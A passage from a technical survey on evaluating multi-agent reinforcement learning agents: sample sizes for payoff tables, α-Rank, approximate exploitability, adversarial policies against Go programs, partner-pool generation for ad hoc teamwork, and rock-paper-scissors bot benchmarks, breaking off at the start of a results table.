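$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

games per combination keep every error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

With 50 policies, a symmetric two-player game has 1,275 pairings, counting each policy against itself. If the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, one payoff per pairing is enough. The bound requires about 54,200 games per pairing to get every entry within 0.01 with 95% confidence, or 69 million games in all. A general-sum game has 2,500 payoffs to estimate, which raises the number of games required only slightly. The next table gives the general-sum figures.

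| Players | Allowed error | Combinations | Games per combination | Total games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 1,275 | 57,600 | 73 million |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1,275 | 2,300 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1,275 | 580 | 730,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 292,825 | 88,000 | 26 billion |
| 4 | 0.1 | 292,825 | 880 | 258 million |

The bound is conservative because it allows for results that are as spread out as possible. If the standard deviation of a payoff were 0.1 instead of the maximum of 0.5, a normal approximation would give about 1,800 games instead of 57,600. If the policies and the game are deterministic, one game per pairing is enough.

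Published payoff tables are often based on far fewer games than the bound requires. Tuyls and colleagues examined a table from the first rounds of a PSRO run in Leduc poker, with three policies per player, payoffs between −13 and 13, and 100 games per combination of policies. For 95% confidence that every entry was within 0.05 of its true value, they would have needed 886,000 games per combination. With 100 games, the same bound guarantees only that the error is below about 4.7, while player 1's equilibrium policy scores only 0.45 more than the next best. For three versions of AlphaGo, which had played each other 63 to 133 times, they could be only 78% confident that the equilibrium's regret was below 0.3 in win probability.

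An evaluator who needs only one equilibrium may not have to estimate every entry this well. But *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out that estimating all the equilibria essentially requires learning the entire game. It also says running the simulator is generally the bottleneck.

Language models make the bottleneck worse, because every move may need a model call. A ten-round match with one call per player per round takes 20 calls, so the 73 million games in the first row would take about 1.5 billion. At an assumed $0.001 per call, those games would cost about $1.5 million. Allowing an error of 0.1 reduces the cost to about $15,000. Negotiations with long transcripts would cost more. Partners that a language model has written as code need no calls during play.

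Most of this computation comes from using the table to set the weights. If the evaluator fixes the weights in advance, it only has to run games that include the evaluated agent. If it draws a partner for each game according to the weights, it needs about 18,400 games to estimate the agent's overall score within 0.01, regardless of the pool's size. Estimating the agent's score with each of 50 partners within 0.05 takes about 1,520 games per partner, or 76,000 in total.

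### Sampling for α-Rank

When $\alpha$ is very large, α-Rank uses only the direction of each payoff difference. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, show how many games it takes to get every direction right. If all the relevant differences are at least $\Delta$ and payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, it is enough to play

$$n>\frac{8M^2\ln(2|S|K/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

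games per combination, where $|S|$ is the number of combinations and $K$ the number of players. With two players, 50 policies each and payoffs in a range of width 1, that means about 2,400 games at 95% confidence if the smallest difference is 0.1, and 244,000 if it is 0.01. No amount of sampling is certain to settle an exact tie. Pools with many near-copies are therefore the hardest to rank.

Rowland and colleagues also give a bound for moderate $\alpha$, but it is too loose to use for planning. For two players with two policies each, payoffs between −1 and 1, $m=50$ and $\alpha=1$, it requires more than $10^{100}$ games per combination to estimate the weights to within 0.01. In their simulations, about 1,000 games per combination gave reasonably accurate weights for a football game with ten agents and a three-player poker game.

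Since the smallest difference is rarely known beforehand, the paper proposes an adaptive method. It keeps a confidence interval for every payoff and a list of the comparisons α-Rank needs. A comparison leaves the list once its two intervals no longer overlap, and further games go only to combinations still on the list. The football game had 900 such comparisons, and the stricter versions of the method used up their limit of 100,000 games without settling them all. One way of choosing games did worse at higher confidence levels because it kept sampling a few close pairs until their intervals separated, which left too few games for the rest. In randomly generated test games, looser intervals needed roughly a tenth as many samples and still produced few errors.

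Evaluators can carry the remaining uncertainty through to the results. Given an interval for every payoff, Rowland and colleagues compute the highest and lowest α-Rank weight each combination could have. Evaluators can then see whether a partner's weight depends on a comparison that is still uncertain.

Some comparisons don't affect the weights. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, illustrate this with two good agents that always beat two bad ones. The second good agent beats the first 55% of the time, so it gets all the weight, and the bad agents get none whichever of them is better. The method of Rowland and colleagues still plays many games between the bad agents, which are exactly tied. Rashid and colleagues instead keep a probability distribution over possible payoff tables. They consider the possible results of every pairing, then choose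 the pairing expected to most reduce their uncertainty about the α-Rank weights.

Choosing one pairing this way took 80,000 α-Rank computations in the four-agent game. That much computation is worthwhile only if the games themselves take a lot of compute, as they do with language models. The method saved few games with four agents but clearly saved games with eight. However, it does so by leaving the results of games between weak partners uncertain, so an evaluator who later gives those partners weight can't rely on those results.

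### The dispute over α-Rank's size

With $N$ players and $k$ policies each, multi-population α-Rank has to weight $k^N$ combinations of policies. Omidshafiei and colleagues called the method tractable because its running time grows polynomially with the number of combinations. In *αα-Rank*, Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020) objected that this number grows exponentially with the number of players. They argued that the input should be the list of each player's policies, which has only $Nk$ items, and conjectured that finding the top-ranked combination from that list is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to exist. According to Yang and colleagues, α-Rank's inventors replied that the input is the finished payoff table, which Yang and colleagues compared to calling the travelling salesman problem easy once someone has listed every possible route.

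Each side is right under its own definition of the input. The objection matters more to an evaluator, because someone has to play the games that fill the table. It applies equally to Nash equilibrium or any other rule that needs a complete table, so it is not a reason to prefer another weighting rule.

The computation is manageable for small groups. Four players with 50 policies each have 6.25 million combinations. Only one player switches at a time, so each combination leads to at most 196 others, and the transition matrix has about 1.2 billion non-zero entries. Twenty players with eight policies each have more than $10^{18}$ combinations. Building the matrix would then cost about $72,000, based on the operation count and hardware price that Yang and colleagues use, but no one could store it or simulate that many combinations.

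Their alternative finds the weights by repeatedly sampling parts of the matrix instead of storing it. On random matrices with 10,000 rows, it ran about 1,000 times faster than a standard implementation. They also combined it with a double oracle step that adds best responses to the top-ranked combination. They tested their approach on problems with up to 33 million combinations. But the worst case is no better than before. The double oracle version also returns only one top combination, which is of little use to an evaluator who wants weights for a whole pool.

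### When training finds no exploit

More games make a payoff table more accurate, but they can't reveal a response that the oracle failed to find. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how large this error can be. They freeze a policy and train an opponent against it, using reinforcement learning and a search that can consult the frozen policy. Whatever the trained opponent wins is a lower bound on what the best possible opponent could win. They first tried this on policies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly:

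| Game | Frozen policy | Trained opponent wins | Best opponent wins | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | plays at random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Texas hold'em with restricted bets | plays at random | 8.71 | 8.80 | 99% |
| Texas hold'em with restricted bets | always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Texas hold'em with restricted bets | always calls | 1.61 | 2.33 | 69% |

The trained opponent missed almost a third of the available winnings against a player who always calls, which is about the simplest way to play poker. An older search method designed for poker found 99% of the winnings against that player, but only 65% against the random player. Since every result is a lower bound on the available winnings, an evaluator can run several methods and keep the highest result.

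In chess, Timbers and colleagues' method beat a program saved early in its training but not later versions. They think the opponent they trained never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. Yet the chess program was far from unbeatable, since even with search it couldn't beat the standard program Stockfish above level 5. When the method finds no exploit, the reason may therefore be only that the first win was too hard to find by chance.

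Anyone who claims that an agent resists exploitation should therefore report how much training the attempted attacks received. Timbers and colleagues suggest using the amount of training needed to find an exploit as a measure of the agent's strength. This training takes a lot of computation. Even in Leduc poker, their method took 150 seconds, five million times as long as an exact calculation, and each attack in chess or Go used 68 specialised processors for a day.

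### The attacks on Go programs

KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. These attackers learned only from their own moves and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. They trained first against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as they began to win.

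The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule against passing early and trained a second attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. This attacker used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

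Amateurs easily beat this attacker, which beats KataGo, which in turn beats the amateurs. We would expect few such cycles at this level of skill if the spinning-top picture were right. An evaluator with a pool of strong Go players would have seen nothing wrong with KataGo, no matter how the pool was weighted, because none of its members played like the attacker.

The attack also worked on other Go programs that had learned by self-play. So partners that share a training method can share a weakness, and a pool made only of such partners may not expose that weakness in an agent trained the same way.

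Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo. The first, which KataGo's developers had already added, was practice games that started from positions taken from the attack. KataGo then never lost to the original attacker, but further training raised that attacker's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the network design had caused the weakness.

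| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds did help when the defender searched further. At 4,096 positions per move, the newly trained attacker won only 4% of its games. But a failed attack can be misleading. The ninth attacker beat three intermediate defenders that had seemed robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

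They suggest that PSRO might discover such attacks automatically and train them away, though they did not try it. PSRO would still depend on its oracle, and over the nine rounds attacks took 18 times as much computation as defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search that needs less computation and no training, and presents it as faster than training an attacker. MADRID collects varied situations in which an agent plays badly, but it does not find partners, so an evaluator would still need a partner that can bring those situations about.

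### Cheaper ways to train responses

PSRO trains a separate response for each player in every round. To save time, researchers have tried training several responses at once, reusing what earlier policies learned, and sharing games between players. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) compares these approaches and introduces a method for sharing games between players.

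Pipeline PSRO trains several policies in parallel, each against the levels below it, and rearranges the levels during training. With four workers, a run could at best finish in a quarter of the time. Total computation does not fall, because the number of responses stays the same. A policy may also train early on against opponents that later change.

NeuPL stores all the policies in one neural network, so a new policy can start with skills that earlier ones have learned. How much computation this saves depends on how well those skills transfer to new opponents, and the method still trains responses one at a time. In a test pool, partners that share most of their network may also fail in the same situations.

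Joint Experience Best Response (JBR) has all players follow the current mixture, records their games, and computes every player's response from the same record. This halves the number of training games with two players and cuts it to a quarter with four. But the record mostly covers play under the current mixture, while a best response may depend on situations that the mixture seldom reaches. In Kuhn poker, where the record covered everything, JBR did almost as well as ordinary PSRO. In Leduc poker, JBR's regret stopped falling while PSRO's kept falling.

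The best remedy was to let each player choose half of its moves using the response still in training. The table shows the effect in Leduc poker over 100 rounds, averaged over three runs. The game counts are calculated from the training budgets that Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek report.

| Training method | Training games | Final regret |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training for each player | 2 million | lowest |
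| Plain JBR | 1 million | clearly higher |
| JBR with half the moves from the new response | 1 million | close to the lowest |
| The same, with separate training every tenth round | about 1.1 million | about the same as the lowest |

These results have no useful guarantee. If players depart from the mixture with probability $\delta$, each response is within $\epsilon$ of the best one, and payoffs span a range $R$, the final regret is at most $\epsilon+2R\delta$. With $\delta=0.5$ this bound is more than $R$, the largest possible regret. With $\delta=0.1$ it is still at least a fifth of $R$.

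JBR also doesn't change how much computing the payoff table takes. If two players each start with one policy and add one per round, they have 101 policies each after 100 rounds, or 10,201 combinations to simulate. Even at 100 games per combination, the table takes slightly more games than all the training under JBR.

Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek also tested three games with continuous movement, such as a chase between teams, where they could not calculate regret exactly. They estimated it by training three new responses for 100,000 games each and keeping the best. By this measure the improved JBR matched ordinary PSRO, though the true regrets could still differ.

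## Experiments in negotiation and cooperation games

Outside two-player zero-sum games, two competent agents can do badly together simply because each learned different habits from its own training partner.

### Agents that trained apart

Lanctot and colleagues call this joint-policy correlation and measure it by swapping partners. They repeat a training run with different random seeds, and each repetition produces one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. Every player 1 policy then plays 100 episodes with every player 2 policy. If $\bar D$ is the average total score of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ the average for all other pairs, the proportional loss is

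$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

The table compares independent learning with the ten-level parallel version of PSRO. It includes laser tag, the apple game, and a game in which both agents score when both reach their destinations. "Strangers" are agents from different repetitions.

| Game | Independent: own partner | Independent: strangers | Loss | PSRO: own partner | PSRO: strangers | Loss |
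|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |
| Collecting apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 139.7 | 138.7 | 0.7% |
| Reaching destinations | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | 90.2 | 91.5 | none |

(For the medium map, Lanctot and colleagues report losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, but the averages they print give 61% and 13%.)

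On the large map, the score with strangers nearly tripled. Most of the improvement came from the first few levels, since the loss there was down to 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five. In the last two games, independent learners already did almost as well with strangers as with their own partners, and training against a mixture lowered scores with strangers by 6% and 14%.

The scores add up both players' points, so a low total in laser tag means that strangers hit each other less often, but it doesn't show whose score fell. The strangers were also trained with the same algorithm and differ only in their seeds, so this is an easier test than pairing agents built in different ways.

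### Seventeen ways to produce a negotiator

Li and Wellman compared agents produced by many algorithms in Deal-or-No-Deal, a game in which two players divide a pool of three kinds of item. Each player has private values for the items, scaled so that the whole pool is worth 10 to each player. The players take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and both get nothing if they never agree.

In the first setting, the players have ten rounds and there is no penalty for delay, so the game resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player makes a final offer that the other can accept or reject. In the second setting, they have up to 30 rounds, but the talks break down with probability 1/8 in each round and the value of a deal shrinks by 6.5% per round.

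The 17 methods were 14 learning methods and three simple scripts. Li and Wellman used ten seeds per method and simulated every pair of the resulting 170 policies 20,000 times, which makes about 578 million negotiations per setting. They then treated each method as one strategy, an even mixture of its ten policies. To see how much the results depended on luck in training, they redrew each method's ten seeds with replacement a million times, rebuilding and solving the 17-by-17 table each time. All million tables reuse the same ten seeds per method, so they don't include policies that training with other seeds might have produced.

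Each method received three scores. NE-regret is how much less it earns than the best reply to the equilibrium. The second score is its average payoff with equal weights on all opponents. The third is a bargaining score,

$$u(\pi,\sigma^*)\,u(\sigma^*,\pi),$$

which multiplies what the method earns against the equilibrium mixture by what that mixture earns against it. Li and Wellman use the product to reward deals that are both valuable and fair. An 8–2 split scores 16 and an even split scores 25. If the players value different items, both might get 7, which scores 49. The best methods averaged about 44.

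The table gives the ranks of six of the 17 methods under each score.

| Method | Setting 1: NE-regret | Setting 1: equal weights | Setting 1: bargaining | Setting 2: NE-regret | Setting 2: equal weights | Setting 2: bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised Nash dynamics with search | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PSRO, final mixture | 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| PSRO, last policy | 6 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
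| Fictitious co-play | 14 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| "Tough" script | 15 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| "Soft" script | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 |

The weights matter most for fictitious co-play, which trains one agent against a varied pool. In this version, the pool held the first and last snapshots from each of 32 self-play runs, plus one from when the players' combined payoff had reached half its final level. In the first setting, fictitious co-play ranks 14th by NE-regret, tenth with equal weights and seventh by bargaining score. The change from tenth to 14th is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. With equal weights, fictitious co-play clearly beats four methods that all have clearly lower NE-regret. Li and Wellman found that its agents are collaborative and agree readily, which may explain why they did better in the second setting, where agreeing early brings a higher payoff.

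Tough never accepts an offer and always proposes a division that gives itself as much as possible. Soft accepts every offer and proposes at random if it moves first. Tough averaged 4.0 points in the first setting and 2.7 in the second, where delay is penalized, while Soft improved from 3.8 to 4.4. Tough's bargaining scores were the lowest in both settings, at 6.6 and 2.3, because its deals leave the other side with almost nothing.

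Li and Wellman discount such flawed opponents as unlikely and warn that easy wins against weak strategies can distort an equally weighted average. As evidence, they report that the same four methods lead in the same order in both settings when ranked by NE-regret, but the leaders change when opponents are weighted equally. A stable ranking can still omit information an evaluator wants. For example, the best reply to Soft is Tough, so Soft is the partner an agent could exploit most. The published scores average over opponents, so they don't show how much each method left for Soft. The bargaining score counts the other side's payoff, but only when the other side plays the equilibrium.

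PSRO, run for 32 rounds with maximum-entropy equilibrium weights, finished in the middle of the field. In the second setting, its last policy did worse than its final mixture and varied more with the seed. Li and Wellman also recorded which method was the best reply to each method. For agents trained by self-play, the best reply was often the same method, a sign of overfitting to partners trained the same way. PSRO showed some of this overfitting too, perhaps because the equilibrium chosen in each round ties the two players' policies together. Fictitious co-play and a neural version of fictitious play, which both weight training partners equally, did not show it strongly.

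### Partners that need different responses

None of these scores shows whether the agent needed to behave differently against different opponents. This question is central to research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a plan beforehand.

Two partners can look different and still test the same thing. Suppose an agent earns a reward for meeting its partner at either of two landmarks. Ten partners who reach landmark A by ten different routes make a varied-looking pool, but an agent that always walks to A does well with all of them. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call such differences superficial. Their method, BRDiv, trains $K$ partners along with a best response to each. Let $C_{ij}$ be the payoff when partner $i$ plays with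 the response trained for partner $j$. The method maximises

$$\sum_i C_{ii}+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}\bigl[(C_{ii}-C_{ij})+(C_{ii}-C_{ji})\bigr],$$

with $\alpha=1$ in the original version. The first sum rewards partners that do well with their own responses. The second rewards incompatibility with everyone else's. They generated four to eight partners in each of three cooperative games, including a simple cooking task. Agents trained with these partners earned more with near-optimal strangers than agents whose training partners differed only in their actions or routes.

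In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) define what the partners should achieve together. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies. A set $C$ is a coverage set if it contains a best response to every possible partner:

$$\forall\,\pi_{-i}\in\Pi\;\;\exists\,\pi^*\in C:\quad u(\pi^*,\pi_{-i})=\max_{\pi_i\in\Pi}u(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

The full definition requires this from every point in the game, not just the start. A minimum coverage set stops being a coverage set if any policy is removed. The set contains responses, not partners, so to build a pool an evaluator still has to find, for each response, a partner to which it is a best response.

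In one example game, two agents each walk to a corner of a grid, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to a partner at any corner is to go to the same corner, so the minimum coverage set has four members. A double oracle run can stop with just one of these corners. Against a partner who chooses at random, going to A or B earns 5.5 on average, while going to C or D earns 5. If both players add A, meeting there becomes the only equilibrium of the small game. The run then stops because no response earns more than the 10 points from meeting at A.

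BRDiv also gives the wrong pool a higher score here. A pool with one partner for each corner scores $36+120\alpha$, while a pool with two partners for A and two for B scores $40+160\alpha$, which is higher for every positive $\alpha$. Partners for C and D lower the score more than duplicates do, because they earn fewer points with their own responses and are fairly compatible with the responses for A and B. An agent that could never learn to meet a partner at C would pass a test with the duplicated pool.

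Rahman, Cui and Stone's alternative, L-BRDiv, turns incompatibility from a goal into a minimum requirement. It maximises $\sum_i C_{ii}$ subject to

$$C_{ii}\ge C_{ij}+\tau\quad\text{and}\quad C_{ii}\ge C_{ji}+\tau\qquad\text{for all } i\neq j,$$

where $\tau$ is a small margin. Duplicates break the rule because their own responses work equally well with each other. The four corners satisfy it for any margin up to 2, and more incompatibility earns nothing extra. In four seeds, L-BRDiv was the only method tested that found all four corners. In a game about collecting three objects, which has six possible orders, it found five orders in three seeds and four in the other. Agents trained with its partners did significantly better with unfamiliar teammates in three of four games. In the fourth, where conventions are completely incompatible anyway, BRDiv was slightly ahead.

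Researchers still use the older objective. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) generates teammates with BRDiv, training ten policies and saving five checkpoints of each. It weights payoffs with the intended partner by 2 and payoffs with every other partner by −0.5. In the corner game, those weights give the complete pool a score of 48 and the duplicated pool a score of 60.

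### Sabotage that looks like diversity

Rewarding incompatibility has a worse side effect than duplicates. In the next game, from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025), both players receive the payoff shown.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a method is meant to find two pairs of players that score well within each pair and badly when they swap partners. The sensible answer is A with C and B with E, since each pair earns 1 and both swapped pairs earn 0. If the first column player switches from C to D, its pair with A earns only 0.9, but it and B now each lose 1 point when they meet. With a weight of 0.25 on incompatibility, as in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, the switch raises the objective from 2 to 2.15, even though D earns less than C whatever the row player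 does.

Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning that the added objective makes a player act against its own interests in the game. L-BRDiv would choose C here if its margin were 1 or less, because C already meets that margin. But if a game has fewer real conventions than requested partners, some partners can meet the margin only by giving up points.

The same thing happens in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. In a small kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues compared three methods that reward incompatibility. The third includes their remedy, rational policy gradient.

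| Method | Score with own partner | Score with the other partner |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi, designed to prevent sabotage | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

When agents from the first two methods meet the wrong partner, they stand in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody can serve a dish. The scores alone would wrongly suggest that these methods had found incompatible ways of cooking. The third result suggests that this kitchen allows very few real differences between competent cooks. An evaluator who judged a pool only by how badly its members play together would have ranked the three methods in almost the reverse order of usefulness.

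### Requiring partners to be rational

The remedy is to require that every policy be a best response to at least one possible partner. In the matrix game, C is a best response to A and E is a best response to B, but D is not a best response to any partner, so it is removed. This condition is weaker than the one in PSRO, which trains each policy against the current mixture. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with four strategies, all four meet the condition, including the reciprocators that some double oracle runs fail to find.

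Checking the condition directly would mean searching through all possible partners. Rational policy gradient builds it into training instead:

1. Give each policy in the pool a manipulator, a second policy that exists only during training.
2. Train the pool policy to maximise its own payoff when it plays with its manipulator.
3. Let the updated pool policies play one another, and calculate the diversity objective from the results.
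4. Adjust each manipulator so that the learning in step 2 leads to a better result in step 3.
5. Repeat, and discard the manipulators at the end.

The diversity objective can therefore change a policy only by changing the partner that policy learns to respond to. The pool policies also practice a little with one another so that they don't behave arbitrarily when they meet.

The method can also find weaknesses in a finished agent. One Overcooked agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner found this way. The agent's policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise round the kitchen, and the new partner moved anticlockwise. Moving anticlockwise is a reasonable way to play, so the low score reveals a real gap in the agent's abilities, unlike a low score caused by a partner blocking the plates.

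It also matters how the search defines a weakness. Lauffer and colleagues tested agents in a game where two players, who cannot see each other, collect coloured coins and earn 1 point if the coins' colours match. An unrestricted attacker collects no coins. Of the two rational attackers, one minimises the agent's reward and the other maximises its regret, which is the gap between its reward and the reward another agent achieves with the same partner.

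| Agent's training | Reward in training | Unrestricted attack | Rational, lowest reward | Rational, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Diversity with rational policy gradient | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Rational attacks on reward | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational attacks on regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted attack gives every agent the same score, so it doesn't distinguish them. The attack on regret finds a serious weakness in the first two agents that the attack on reward misses. An evaluator who had used only the attack on reward would have judged the self-play agent robust.

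Training two diverse policies with this method takes about twice as long as training one, and the manipulators roughly triple that time. No theorem guarantees that the resulting policies are rational. Lauffer and colleagues applied the diversity version only to cooperative games.

Researchers disagree about whether a pool should leave saboteurs out. Rahman, Cui and Stone argue against excluding them, because real teammates may behave that way. In their own experiments, however, they removed information about the teammate from agents' observations, so agents could not sabotage the wrong partner. A partner with whom nobody can score is useless for testing skill, but it may be worth including in a test of conduct, to see whether the agent retaliates, gives up or keeps trying to help. The evaluator then needs to record what the agent does, because its score will be low in any case.

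### Partners chosen by the agent's regret

*ROTATE*, by Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), builds the pool and the agent together. In each round, it trains a new partner to maximise the agent's cooperative regret,

$$u\bigl(\mathrm{BR}(\pi),\pi\bigr)-u(\text{agent},\pi),$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi)$ is the best response to partner $\pi$. It then adds the partner to the pool and trains the agent with the whole pool. The loop resembles PSRO, but the new policy has a different goal. A PSRO policy in a cooperative game tries to do well with the existing partners, which favours the convention they already share. A partner that maximises regret has to show that someone else could cooperate with it better than the agent does.

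Regret alone still permits sabotage, so the method also rewards the partner for doing well with its best response, with weight $\lambda$. If $R^{\max}$ is the most any partner could earn with its best response and $R^{\min}$ the least any partner could earn with the agent, the trained partner and its best response earn at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}R^{\max}+\frac{1}{\lambda+1}R^{\min}.$$

With $\lambda=3$, for instance, they get at least three quarters of the way from the minimum to the maximum.

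This guarantee covers only play with the best response from the start of the game. A partner could meet it and still block the kitchen as soon as the agent makes a move that the best response never would. Wang, Nativi and colleagues point out that the rationality condition of Lauffer and colleagues has the same gap. *ROTATE* therefore measures both regret and competence from situations that arise during play with the agent and during play with the best response. In a five-round matching game with a sabotage move, a partner trained only on regret measured from the start of the game chose sabotage with near certainty in over a third of the 341 possible situations. A partner trained with the *ROTATE* objective chose it with a probability close to zero in all of them.

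Agents got their highest payoffs with unfamiliar partners when the weight on competence was moderate, so partners in a training pool can be too cooperative as well as too hostile.

Some regret is unavoidable, so a bad result does not always reflect a flaw in the agent. Suppose two agents must each grab one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they choose different ones. No agent can do well both with a partner who always takes the first object and with one who always takes the second, because it must choose before it can observe its partner. A worst-case score would penalize every agent for this. Wang, Nativi and colleagues draw training partners with equal weights for a related reason, which is that concentrating on the worst ones could stall training on conflicts the agent can't resolve.

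The experiments covered five Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners for each and 64 episodes per partner. The method had the highest average score in five of the six environments, ahead of methods including COLE, which also uses empirical games to build partners for cooperation. In the remaining kitchen, where the cooks can work almost independently, a method that trains against partners that minimise the agent's score did best.

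Average scores again hid differences between partners. In two kitchens, CoMeDi scored about as well as *ROTATE* on average, but mainly because of high scores with independently trained partners, while *ROTATE*'s scores were more even across partners. Fictitious co-play also did especially well with the independently trained partners, probably because it builds its training pool from agents of the same kind.

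## Tests against opponents the method did not produce

Any pool looks strong when tested only against its own members, and in large games nobody can compute an exact best response to reveal its weaknesses. The best available check is therefore to test it against opponents from another source, which are less likely to share the oracle's biases and failures.

In *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting games, PSRO agents had Elo ratings of 1262 and 1517 on the two sides of the screen, compared with 1082 and 1164 for agents trained by independent learning. But when the researchers froze the PSRO agents and trained a new opponent against them, the new opponent succeeded 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the side. People could also beat the trained models fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

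### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors programs

The best-documented set of outside opponents comes from *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023). A match has 1,000 throws, each worth 1 point to the winner and −1 to the loser, so scores run from −1,000 to 1,000. The opponents are 43 bots from two programming competitions in the early 2000s. Some always play rock or follow a fixed sequence. Copybot plays whatever would have beaten the agent's last move. The two competition winners, Iocaine Powder and Greenberg, run many predictors of the opponent's next move and follow whichever has worked best so far.

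Write $u(\pi,b)$ for what agent $\pi$ scores on average in a match against bot $b$. The benchmark reports the average return $R$, the loss to the worst opponent $L$, and their difference:

$$R(\pi)=\frac{1}{43}\sum_b u(\pi,b),\qquad L(\pi)=-\min_b u(\pi,b),\qquad R(\pi)-L(\pi).$$

An agent that chooses every throw at random plays the equilibrium strategy. It averages zero, and no opponent can expect to beat it, though by chance its worst measured result was a loss of 9.3. To do better, an agent has to exploit the weak bots, which means following patterns that a strong bot might detect. Greenberg averages 288.2 and loses only 3.7 to the opponent it does worst against.

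Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues also measured how well the 43 bots work as a test. For each bot, they trained eight reinforcement learners to beat it. The best learner won 420 points per match on average, while the most damaging of the 43 bots won 316. The best opponent from the fixed, hand-written set therefore won about 75% as much as the best learner trained for the purpose, and even the learners may have missed some weaknesses.

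The bots aren't fully independent of one another, since their programmers wrote them for the same contests and Greenberg extends Iocaine Powder. When IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained against all 43, it averaged 220 points against them. When it trained against only 33, it averaged 120 to 130 against the other ten. Much of what it learned carried over to new opponents, but over 40% of its winnings depended on having trained against the bots it faced.

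### Best responses written as code

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues keep the PSRO loop but have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each new policy as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules, the required form of the program, and either the source code of the opponents in the pool or a description of how they play. A language model can also write that description.

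The experiments used three ways of producing the response. In the zero-shot version, the model writes one program and the loop accepts it. In linear refinement, the model gets its program's score against the equilibrium mixture and tries again if the program is losing, up to ten times. This version stops once the program breaks even, so it may not find a best response. The third version uses AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps many programs at once, has a language model modify them, and favours those with high scores against the mixture.

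After 20 rounds, they played the final equilibrium mixture against the 43 bots, which had taken no part in the run. The table compares their results with those of the 2023 benchmark. "Neural PSRO" is their baseline, which uses IMPALA to train a recurrent neural network as each response.

| Player | Average return | Worst loss | Difference |
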